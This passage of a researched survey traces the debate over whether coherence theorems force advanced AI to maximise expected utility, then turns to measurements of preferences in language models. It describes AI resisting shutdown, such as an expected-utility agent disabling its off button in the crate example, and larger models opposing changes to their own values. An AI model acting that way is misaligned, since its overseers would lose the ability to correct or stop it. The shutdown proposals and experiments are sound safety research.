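- *Savage's theorem* is a representation theorem that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, along with its utilities. An agent that breaks one of Savage's axioms isn't an expected utility maximiser, but the theorem doesn't imply that it loses anything.
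- *The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem* is another representation theorem, for preferences about which propositions are true. It doesn't involve losses either.
- *Cox's theorem* establishes that degrees of belief behave like probabilities if they meet certain conditions. It concerns neither losses nor preferences.
- *Dutch book arguments* do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief and how it updates them when evidence arrives.
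- *The complete class theorem* connects dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

An example shows where completeness enters the complete class theorem. Suppose the world is in one of two states, and an agent's policy scores 2 in both. One rival policy scores 3 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another scores 0 and 3. Neither rival dominates the agent's policy. Flipping a coin between them doesn't either, because it averages 1.5 in each state. As the theorem requires, some probabilities make the agent's policy the best. For example, if each state has a probability of 50%, the agent's policy has an expected score of 2 and each rival has 1.5.

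If the policy scored only 1 in each state, the coin flip would dominate it. No probabilities would then make the policy the best option, because the rival suited to the likelier state would have an expected score of at least 1.5.

The scores in this example are utilities, so the agent must already be able to put all the results on one scale. An agent with gaps in its preferences can't do that, so it has no scores to average and the proof doesn't apply to it.

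### How the claim spread

Thornley's appendix collects passages in which people assert or imply that such theorems exist. It begins with Omohundro's 2007 paper. Omohundro described the paper's argument about gambles as a simpler version of Green's 1987 argument. Green had assumed all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except independence, and claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of independence. Omohundro presented his version as a derivation of the whole von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

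A year later, in *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro took it as given that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has vulnerabilities. According to a LessWrong post, a person can be money-pumped only to the extent that their preferences deviate from the axioms. Yudkowsky then used the idea in his Stanford talk, on Arbital and in his 2017 essay, where he invoked a large family of theorems instead of one.

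The appendix also quotes people who doubted the argument for danger. Shah, for instance, introduced coherence arguments in his 2018 post by saying that anyone who deviates from expected utility theory must be executing a dominated strategy. Wentworth, in his review of Yudkowsky's essay, warned readers not to confuse coherence theorems with von Neumann and Morgenstern's, then said that coherence theorems prove that any system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or throws away resources. Grace made the claim in 2021 with the caveat that the situations in which an agent loses may never arise.

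The passages don't prove who copied whom, but they suggest that the mistake lasted because the people best placed to catch it were arguing about what follows from the theorem, and both sides gained by treating the mathematics as settled.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* came out after most of these texts, and Thornley doesn't count its arguments as theorems because they rest on assumptions about how a rational agent chooses. Gustafsson notes that his money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so if his money pump for completeness fails, the others depend on an unsupported assumption.

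### The egg and the wedding album

Completeness can seem to need no argument, because an agent offered two options has to do something. On this view, an agent that reliably takes the first option prefers it, and one whose choice varies is presumably indifferent.

Thornley answered that there are two ways to lack a preference. One is indifference, where any improvement to one option, however small, makes someone prefer it. For example, someone offered either of two pots of ten dollars doesn't care which she gets, but if we add a dollar to one, she will want that one.

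If she instead chooses between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may again have no preference. But this time, she may well still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. The dollar doesn't decide the choice because she didn't value the two options equally to begin with. This is a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of the options, and completeness rules it out.

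An agent with a gap looks easy to exploit. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the following money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. Our collector owns the egg and hears both offers in advance:

1. Keep the egg, in which case the trading ends, or give it up and go on.
2. Take the album, or take the egg back minus a dollar.

She has no preference between the egg and the album, so she may trade the egg for the album. She also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she may then pay a dollar to trade back. She ends up with the egg she started with and a dollar less, which is worse by her own standards than keeping the egg.

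But nothing forces her to do this. Someone with circular preferences wants each trade that ruins him, whereas the collector could have taken the album without acting against any preference. Thornley proposed that an agent with gaps should never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. Giving up the egg counts as turning it down, so the policy forbids the collector from then choosing the egg minus a dollar, which is worse, and she takes the album.

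Thornley proved that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose an agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only by forbidding B, because the agent prefers A to B, and leaving only C, although the agent prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C. It could foresee that both remaining options would be worse than A, so it would have taken A at the start.

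Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences are supposed to compel each step towards the loss. It relies on his principle that options no longer available can't make a choice irrational. Since the collector has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, he reasons, taking the egg back can't be the mistake. Yet the two choices together leave her worse off than she needed to be, so the mistake must have been giving up the egg. He concludes that a rational agent would keep the egg whenever giving it up leads to such a choice, and uses this rule to build a sequence of offers that leads anyone with a gap to a loss.

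Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, a forecast about AI needs the premise that advanced AIs will in fact ignore options they have turned down. It is hard to see why they would, if remembering those options protects them from losses and doesn't keep them from anything they want. One commenter also rejected Gustafsson's rule for rational agents. In a choice between fruits, the rule makes the slightest risk of ending up with a worse banana a decisive reason to take a good banana now instead of holding out for an apple. That would make sense if the apple and the banana were exactly tied, but the example assumes that they aren't.

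The policy needed one repair. Suppose an agent turns down $40 in favor of a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of paying $100, and the ticket loses. If someone then offers the agent $39, the original policy forbids accepting it, because $39 is worse than the $40 the agent turned down. When a commenter raised this kind of case, Thornley restricted the policy to situations in which the agent hasn't learned anything relevant since it made the earlier choice.

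### Shah's theorem and the argument over words

Shah was one of the first to object, although he agreed with much of Thornley's reasoning. He thought it was simply wrong to say that coherence theorems don't exist, and proved a small one in the comments. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent in world x would pay to move to world y. Assume that nobody can lead the agent from world to world and back to its starting point while collecting a positive total. Then

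if A(x, y) > 0 and A(y, z) > 0, then A(z, x) < 0

Suppose the agent would pay $2 to go from x to y and $3 to go from y to z. If it would then go back to x for free, it would end up where it started with $5 less, which contradicts the assumption. So it will go back to x only if someone pays it.

Shah's theorem draws a conclusion about preferences from the absence of money pumps. Shah himself pointed out that it implicitly assumes completeness, because the agent, A, assigns a price to every move between two worlds. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles, which an agent can avoid while still being far from maximising expected utility.

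Thornley and Shah also disagreed about the word "theorem". Thornley had written that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, need substantive assumptions. Shah objected that every theorem has the form "if X, then Y", and that X is an assumption. Thornley replied that you can prove "if James is a bachelor, then James is unmarried" without assuming that James is a bachelor.

By the end, Shah and Thornley agreed on the mathematics. An agent with complete and transitive preferences that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and no known theorem shows this without assuming completeness and transitivity. They also agreed that coherence theorems can't establish AI risk on their own. Shah thought that Thornley had chosen an odd definition of "coherence theorem" and was blaming people for ordinary shorthand, since any plain English summary of a theorem leaves out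 some conditions. He would have preferred advice to mention completeness more often. Thornley thought that anyone who had the complete class theorem in mind could easily have mentioned it, and wouldn't have cited Cox and Savage as well.

Thornley seems right about this. Shah's defence works for a condition that readers would grant without thinking. But an agent with gaps in its preferences violates completeness, and whether capable AIs will have such gaps is part of what the argument was supposed to settle.

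### Did anyone make the claim?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that Thornley had attacked a position nobody held. He wrote that it is trivially easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that satisfies the axioms except in one tiny matter that never comes up. He was confident that almost everyone in the appendix knew this. He compared the post to one announcing that "there are no voting impossibility theorems" because Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections has assumptions that some voting systems don't meet.

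Thornley answered that he was attacking a weaker claim than Habryka supposed, namely that every agent that isn't an expected utility maximiser would follow a dominated strategy in at least *some* situation. Habryka's AI with one tiny flaw is consistent with this claim, since a clever enough opponent could create the situation that exposes the flaw. But the collector with her policy is a counterexample, because no sequence of offers she can foresee would exploit her.

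People did make this weaker claim. Omohundro wrote that a utility function *must* represent an agent's preferences if the agent is to avoid vulnerabilities. Arbital's page on coherence theorems suggests that we might prove that an agent "must be executing dominated strategies" if its behaviour fits no consistent ordering, and adds that this is broadly the content of such theorems. Yudkowsky hedged a great deal about how coherent a real AI would be, as Habryka said, but not about preferential gaps.

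Other readers preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition of a coherence theorem, as one showing that some inconsistency brings some penalty. Thornley replied that anyone may use the term that way but must then specify the inconsistency and the penalty. He argued that, once they do, either no theorem fits or the one that fits doesn't support the argument's conclusion about expected utility.

Habryka also asked for an example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem very dumb. Another commenter offered three. Working out a preference between every two things might take a system too much computation. A system might learn its values from people, whose own values have gaps. Or its makers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, so that it declines trades in both directions there. These are plausible, though the last could also count as a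 preference for doing nothing.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's response was short. For transitivity, he gave the usual example of an agent with circular preferences that pays a penny for each trade around the circle. For completeness, he wrote that whenever an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, since the agent had no reason to object. The complete class theorem would apply once both conditions held, and he declared Thornley's title refuted.

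But an agent with a gap does have a reason to object. The collector may not mind swapping the egg for the album, but she does mind ending up with less than she started with, and her policy makes her refuse the swap that would cause that. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent without being dominated, and suggested that Thornley was in effect pointing at a rock and observing that nobody can money-pump it. Thornley replied that a rock has complete preferences if we describe it as indifferent between everything. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine an arbitrarily powerful agent with a gap between A and B, and also between B and a slightly worse A.

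Yudkowsky asked what Thornley's agent would do, and added that an agent follows a dominated strategy when it passes up free money, as well as when someone takes money from it. Another commenter replied that an agent that can't compare an apple with a banana will still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000. It may refuse the same swap for some smaller sum, but so does any trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one, and we don't usually call traders irrational for that. Nobody in the discussion produced a sequence of offers that forced Thornley's agent to lose.

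Two other readers, Charlie Steiner and Lucius Bushnaq, made a subtler defence. They argued that decision theory concerns what an agent does, whatever goes on inside it. If the collector always honours her earlier choices, then after enough trades she will act as though her preferences were complete. Thornley agreed that after choosing the egg over the album, she must act as if she prefers the egg to the album minus a dollar, but said she could still choose either when offered the egg and the album again. A wide enough variety of past choices would eventually determine all the others, but this could take a very long time or never happen.

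He also denied that coherence arguments can rely on behaviour alone. As with Yudkowsky's traveller, whether an agent wastes money by trading in a circle depends on what it cares about, so we have to specify what it cares about to predict whether it will stop. Once we have done that, we can also look for gaps in its preferences by offering it small improvements and observing its choices.

Thornley had more trouble in the discussion of transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Its preferences are neither transitive nor circular. A commenter built a money pump in which the agent first chooses between A and C. If it takes C, it may pay a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A. It could then end up with A but two cents poorer than if it had chosen A at the start.

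If the agent knows about the later offers, it will foresee this and take A at the start. The commenter then changed the game so that choosing A at the start costs a penny. The agent still takes A, because it would rather lose one cent than two. But in a plain choice between A and C with no later offers, it sometimes takes C. So it pays a penny to avoid a choice that differs from the plain one only in having *more* options.

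Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, even though the agent never settles for something worse than an available alternative and so doesn't follow a dominated strategy. He also said he had become less sure that an AI will know what offers are coming. If it doesn't, the original money pump works, and advanced AIs may have transitive preferences after all. He still held his main claim, that there is no money pump for completeness. But the same doubt weakens his proof that the policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences, because the proof assumes the agent knows what offers are coming.

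### A theorem about final states

In August 2024, Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* presented a theorem about an agent that moves between states of the world one step at a time. The current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, and the agent cares only about the final state. The theorem involves no trades, money or opponents.

Suppose there are three rooms, red, blue and green, and a robot can move from any room to any other at each step. Its policy is to stay where it is. If this policy is optimal, the robot must value red at least as highly as blue, because it stays in red when it could move to blue. It also stays in blue when it could move to red, so it must value the two equally. The same reasoning applies to green. The policy is therefore optimal only if the robot values all three rooms equally, and then any other policy would be just as good.

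If the robot instead left the green room for the red one whenever it could, and otherwise stayed put, we could describe it as valuing red and blue at 1 and green at 0. Wentworth and Lorell proved that a policy rules out unequal values if and only if inconsistencies of this kind link all the final states, directly or through a chain. The proof also works for roughly optimal agents. If the robot comes within some small amount of the best achievable value, each inconsistency implies that two states differ in value by at most a similarly small amount.

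This is a good answer to the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Shah's construction works by assigning utility at every step, so it doesn't apply if the agent cares only about a distant result. Wentworth and Lorell attributed most such objections to ignorance, but exempted Shah, who knew that his was misleading on its own and used it to make a different point.

Earlier the same year, Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* had also used computer memory to explain coherence without relying on exploitation. A program that calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, can save time by storing the numbers it has already found. If someone changes the stored 3 to a 4, the stored numbers are no longer consistent, whether or not anyone exploits the error. An agent that stores estimates of how good various situations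 are has to keep them consistent in the same way.

The toy theorem doesn't supply what Thornley said was missing. It starts by assigning a number to each final state, which makes the agent's preferences complete. It also doesn't show that an inconsistent agent follows a dominated strategy. If the robot has preferential gaps between all three rooms, it may naturally stay put, which leaves it no worse off by its own standards. The robot's choices depend only on the time and the room it is in, whereas Thornley's policy requires an agent to remember which options it has turned down. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that their proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in.

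One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* complained of a switch between two claims: that some utility function fits an AI, which is unobjectionable, and that the AI maximises a utility function from the restricted set concerned with distant results, which would be alarming. The commenter wanted an argument that a superintelligent AI's utility function would come from that set, which is the premise Shah had asked for six years earlier.

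### A committee in place of a maximiser

Even if an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation, it might not keep those gaps. Wentworth had considered such agents before Thornley did, in a 2019 post called "Why Subagents?". He argued that we can often describe them as committees in which each member has a utility function and can veto any trade.

Suppose one member of a two-person committee prefers the egg to the album, the other prefers the album, and both like money. If the committee owns the egg, the second member wants to swap and the first vetoes it. If it owns the album, the first wants to swap and the second vetoes it. The committee keeps whichever object it has, even if offered an extra dollar to swap, and no single utility function over the two objects can explain why. Wentworth thought this model might describe people and markets better than expected utility does.

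His committee trades only when it strictly prefers the offer to what it has. This protects it from the offers that could leave the collector worse off, because it won't give up the egg. But it can miss a profit. Suppose somebody offers to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. The committee refuses the first swap and keeps the egg, when it could have had the egg and the dollar. Thornley pointed out that this is a dominated strategy too.

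A commenter on Thornley's post suggested that an agent with transitive preferences and some gaps might behave as if it picked one of several utility functions at random before each game and maximised that one until the end. It would strictly prefer A to B only if all of its utility functions ranked A higher. Thornley thought this sounded right and knew of a theorem that roughly matched it. So there may be a weaker kind of coherence theorem that leads to a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

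Wentworth himself came to doubt that committees last. He and Lorell replied to Thornley in June 2023 with "Why Not Subagents?", which argues that the members would do better to strike a bargain. Suppose the committee expects one of two trades to come up, each with a 50% chance:

- One trade would be worth 10 to the first member and would lose the second member 1.
- The other would be worth 10 to the second member and would lose the first member 1.

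One member vetoes each trade, so neither ever happens and both members gain nothing. But if they agree in advance to accept whichever trade comes up, each can expect

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5

Both members would sign. From then on, the committee accepts any trade in which one member gains more than the other loses, so it acts as if it had a single utility function, the sum of the members' utilities. The committee has removed the gap because both members wanted to.

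This is a better argument for completeness than the money pumps, because it gives the agent a positive reason to change. But it requires the committee's members to foresee the trades, compare gambles on them, and bind themselves to an agreement that one of them will later regret. If gaps in their own preferences prevent them from comparing the gamble with doing nothing, they may not want to sign. The committee is also only a way for observers to describe the agent, so an AI whose gaps fit that description needn't contain two parties who can negotiate. Bales's point about the effort of becoming a maximiser also applies, since the agent has to find the right terms before it can benefit from them.

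The researcher Sami Petersen addressed the formal side later in 2023, in "Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences". Thornley's policy depends on what the agent has already turned down. Taken literally, it lets someone who owns the egg refuse every trade and so miss out on the egg plus a dollar. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. In outline, the agent rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, and afterwards keeps to plans that would have passed this test at the beginning.

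In the example, the rule forbids keeping the egg, because the agent could do better by trading twice and ending up with the egg and a dollar. The agent may make both trades or stop with the album. In the original money pump, the rule also forbids the plan that ends with the egg minus a dollar, because the agent could have kept the egg. Petersen proved that an agent that follows his rule avoids dominated strategies without completing its preferences.

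He also considered whether the agent would gradually come to behave as if it had no gaps, which he called *trammelling*. This could happen because a long sequence of foreseen offers rules out more and more plans, but he argued that it needn't go far enough to make the gaps disappear. His result means that an agent with gaps can protect itself, so its designers don't have to choose between gaps and competence. But he didn't claim that an AI would follow his rule on its own. An AI that is free to redesign itself might still prefer Wentworth and Lorell's bargain.

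### Gaps that make an AI accept shutdown

Thornley had a practical reason to care about this, because he thought preferential gaps could make it possible for an AI to accept shutdown. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had wondered whether such an AI would have to stop being a utility maximiser.

Thornley approached the problem with a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions of this 2024 result. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are on the menu. The agent reasons backwards from later choices, treats two gambles alike if they differ only in how they divide probability between equally good parts, and cares about tampering with the button only for its effects. He also assumed completeness. Under these conditions, the agent picks whichever action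 leads to the gamble it prefers. It therefore leaves the button alone only if it values staying on and shutting down almost equally, as in MIRI's example with the off switch.

In "The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution", published in February 2024, Thornley proposed giving up completeness by training an AI to have preferences only between courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time. For example, the AI would prefer packing ten crates to nine if it runs for a day, and a hundred to ninety-nine if it runs for ten days. But it would have no preference between packing ten crates in one day and a hundred in ten days, and adding a crate to either option wouldn't create one.

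Suppose that disabling the off button would take as much effort as packing one crate:

| | Shut down after one day | Runs for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% chance, 10 crates | 50% chance, 100 crates |
| Disable it | 10% chance, 9 crates | 90% chance, 99 crates |

An AI that maximised the expected number of crates would disable the button, since

- leaving it alone yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 crates
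- disabling it yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90 crates

Thornley's AI compares the options one length of time at a time. Disabling the button means one crate fewer whether the AI runs for one day or ten. Disabling it also makes a long run more likely, but the AI doesn't count that as a benefit, so it leaves the button alone. In a later paper, Thornley derived a stronger rule, under which the AI maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions change the chances of running for different lengths of time. If it gave the two lengths equal weight, it would score leaving the button alone at 55 and disabling it at 54.

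The bargaining argument matters so much here because if something in the AI's training or its own reasoning closed the gap, the AI would acquire an exchange rate between a day's work and ten days' work, and would again have a reason to interfere with the button. Thornley's policy of honouring past choices is supposed to let the AI keep the gap without becoming exploitable.

The proposal also has limits even if the gap lasts. It works only if resisting shutdown takes some effort. If disabling the button made packing faster, the AI would disable it for the sake of the crates. And because the AI won't give up anything to make shutdown less likely, it won't give up anything to keep shutdown possible either. Much like the AI on MIRI's building site, it wouldn't spend a crate's worth of effort repairing a broken shutdown button.

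In "Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice" (2024), Thornley and four colleagues tested a way to train such preferences. Their agents moved around small grids and collected coins. Each agent would shut down after a set number of moves unless it used some of them to reach a button that delayed the shutdown. An ordinary reward for coins teaches an agent to choose whichever run length yields the most coins. The researchers therefore reduced the reward when an agent kept choosing the same length over a series of attempts. They also scored the coins it collected relative to the most it could have collected in a run of that length.

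Agents with the ordinary reward settled on one length almost every time. Those with the new reward chose between the lengths more or less at random, and still collected nearly all the coins available at the length they chose. An agent with a gap in its preferences might well choose at random, but so would an indifferent agent. To tell the two apart, we would have to add coins to one of the runs and see whether the agent keeps choosing at random, as Thornley did with the dollar and the egg.

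The experiment shows that a reward can produce this pattern in very simple agents. These agents had no model of themselves or their operators and couldn't change their own preferences or bargain over them, so the experiment does not test Wentworth and Lorell's prediction.

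## 2023–2026: Measuring coherence in trained models

Thornley and his colleagues chose the preferences they wanted their coin-collecting agents to have and designed a reward to produce them. Nobody had done that for *large language models*, the systems that looked most likely to lead to advanced AI. These are neural networks that developers first train to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text, then train further by rewarding answers that people like or programs that pass a test. Developers never write down a utility function like the one Yudkowsky wrote for his cauldron-filling robot.

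Language models also let researchers measure coherence. Shah had pointed out that nobody can restart a future superintelligence from a saved state and offer it different options, but researchers can do this to a language model with a few lines of code. They could check whether more capable models choose more consistently, and critics could argue from how these networks learn instead of from what an ideal agent would do.

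### What training rewards and what it produces

In July 2022, Alex Turner, who had proved the theorems about power-seeking, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* against assuming that an AI rewarded for something will end up wanting reward, so that its reward function is also its utility function. He called an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A robot rewarded for eating pizza is a reward optimiser only if it would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward another way.

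Turner thought common training methods wouldn't generally produce such agents. In the simplest of these methods, the network takes an action a in a situation s and the reward is R. The algorithm then changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action, the gradient ∇ log π is the direction of change that would raise that probability, and α sets the size of the step. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time. But R only scales the change, so the network need not receive R as an input or represent it. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the pizza, which might be a habit of heading towards the smell of cheese.

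Turner's argument doesn't refute the coherence argument, since an agent that cares only about pizza can still maximise expected utility. Turner showed that we can't simply infer an AI's utility function from the reward its developers choose. That doesn't reassure anyone who doubts, as Yudkowsky did, that training gives an AI the goals its developers intend.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his claim to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour without teaching it to predict consequences. The LessWrong post *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts the essayist Gwern's argument against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. A program that learns to predict its reward and then searches for the plan with the highest prediction does aim at reward. Which of them is right about future AI depends on the methods developers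 use.

Turner and Quintin Pope had a broader account of values, called *shard theory*. It holds that a value is an influence on decisions that particular contexts activate and that training strengthens or weakens. For example, a woman may think mostly about her work at her desk and mostly about her children at home, without trading one off against the other at a fixed rate throughout her life.

In 2023 DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* used this theory to argue against the view of AI as a utility maximiser. DragonGod defined strong coherence as always choosing roughly the action with the highest expected value under one fixed utility function over states of the world. Humans and other animals don't behave like this. Natural selection favoured mammals that left more descendants, but produced animals that value play, friendship and love for their own sake. DragonGod expected training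 to produce a similar collection of values in AIs, and saw no reason for an agent with such values to replace them. DragonGod asked one opponent whether he would take a pill that turned him into a maximiser of a simple utility function.

One commenter proposed a compromise in which agents will remove conflicts among the things they care about most, but won't become maximisers in every respect, because their present values would oppose this. Another pointed out that an agent with a mixture of values can still *build* a maximiser, and that someone determined enough could put any capable mind inside a loop that proposes plans, scores them and carries out the best. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a competent maximiser, because people can only find capable systems by a search such as training. The second commenter thought someone might know how in five years, and that AIs might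 work it out sooner.

DragonGod also asked for evidence of systems that become more coherent as their developers scale them up.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that the model picks one outcome over the other. The 500 descriptions form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked only about the pairs they expected to learn most from.

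They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Every outcome gets a bell curve, with a mean μ for how much the model values it and a variance σ² for how much that value fluctuates. The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1.5, y has a mean of 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5, the bracket equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better the fitted curves predict choices that the researchers held back, the more the model behaves as if it had a utility function.

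The researchers tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, and used scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to rank their capability. More capable models came closer to expected utility maximisation on every measure:

- Their choices were more decisive, and a fitted utility function predicted them better.
- They had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.
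- The value they gave a lottery was closer to the average value of its prizes.
- They more often acted on their rankings. When a question such as which painting to save from a museum fire let them answer freely, the largest models named their own highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

This is the best evidence so far for the prediction that capability brings coherence, particularly since nobody had trained these models to have consistent preferences across such varied outcomes. Random choices between each pair of three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time, so a rate below 1% is far lower than chance. But 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a 1% rate would still mean over 200,000 cycles. Many of those may involve near-ties, from which a trader could extract very little.

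The result on completeness is weaker than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues treated growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent that is exactly indifferent between many options also satisfies that axiom. An agent with preferential gaps violates it, but still has to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged that decisive answers could still be arranged at random, so they tested separately for cycles.

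One of their findings is evidence against coherence. They had models choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to 60 months later, and found that larger models discount the future *hyperbolically*, as people do. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment n months away by 1 + 0.1n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,300 in six months, because it values the later payment at about $813. If both payments are delayed by two years, it values them at about $294 and $325 and prefers the $1,300. An agent that kept discounting this way would pay to switch to the later sum, then pay to switch back two years afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future.

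They also looked at what the models valued. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers surely hadn't intended. MIRI had warned that advanced AI would want to gain power and preserve its own values. The larger models, which were also more consistent, were more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, with exceptions, but they were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. Mazeika and colleagues found this opposition to change worrying, but stressed that it wasn't evidence of models actively resisting such changes.

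### How much depends on the question

If researchers present the options in both orders, a model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time. It will look indifferent between the outcomes even though its answers don't depend on them. Averaging over both orders stops this habit from favouring one outcome, but it also hides how much the wording matters. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, cites earlier work in which switching the order of the options, or negating a statement, made answers less consistent. The paper still defends forced choices, because developers train models to sound neutral and they often answer open questions evasively.

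*Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the option of answering that they had no preference or that it depends. When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave these neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice makes all of these look like preferences. Some neutral answers may be trained caution, and others may reflect indifference or a gap in the model's preferences. Thornley's test, which slightly improves one option, could distinguish indifference from a gap.

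Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, based a test on such improvements. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After discarding sets in which the order of the versions was doubtful, they kept 100 seven-step "ladders". They compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with consistent values should choose a higher step at least as often as a lower one. A model that chooses the seven steps 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% of the time fails, because it chooses the fifth step less often than the fourth.

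Such a reversal can amount to circular preferences. A model may prefer A to B and an improved version, A+, to A, but then prefer B to A+. These are the shares of comparisons without any reversal in one family of OpenAI models, from smallest to largest:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

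Letting a model reason before answering helped at every size. Size didn't help consistently, since Mini did better than the full model in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues concluded that the earlier work had overstated how coherent models are. They acknowledge that their strict test is unforgiving. An indifferent model can fail it through small random dips, so a failure doesn't always mean that someone could exploit the model. The results still show that a utility function can fit a fixed list of choices well but generalise poorly to slightly different ones.

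Mazeika and colleagues' original finding also holds for newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

They then asked whether these preferences motivate anything. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked highly and sometimes one it had ranked low. A panel of other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake:

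- The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.
- An entry written after an explicit plea for effort beat one written without it 76.8% of the time.
- An entry written to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against one with no sponsor.

The models could therefore do better work, and a consequence mentioned in the prompt could affect its quality, but their own rankings of outcomes didn't. An expected utility maximiser with those rankings would try harder for an outcome it liked, provided it believed the sponsor and the effort had little downside. Zhou and Ackerman concluded that coherent answers about outcomes aren't evidence of goals that affect behaviour elsewhere. This is a serious problem for any argument from Mazeika and colleagues' curves to Omohundro's chess robot.

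### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google, doubted that intelligence and coherence go together. In his 2023 blog post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he observed that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet often behave in inconsistent, self-defeating ways. He proposed that the smarter an entity is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal.

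He tested this by asking acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 animals and other organisms, famous people, organisations and machine learning models. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. The entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held separately for living creatures, organisations and machine learning models.

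Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and one weakness was that the raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. He had asked them to consider both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. An entity can meet the second criterion without meeting the first. For example, a large company may have many projects that no simple goal explains but that don't interfere with one another. As he admitted, raters may also mistake a clever plan they don't understand for incoherence.

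Readers on LessWrong objected that an AI doesn't have to be more coherent than people to be a danger to them. Humans are less coherent than sea anemones on these rankings, but have harmed sea anemones much more than sea anemones have harmed them. The objection is consistent with Sohl-Dickstein's own suggestion that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that applies 90% of them coherently has an effective capability of 9, while one with 100 units that applies only half of them coherently has 50.

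### Splitting errors into bias and variance

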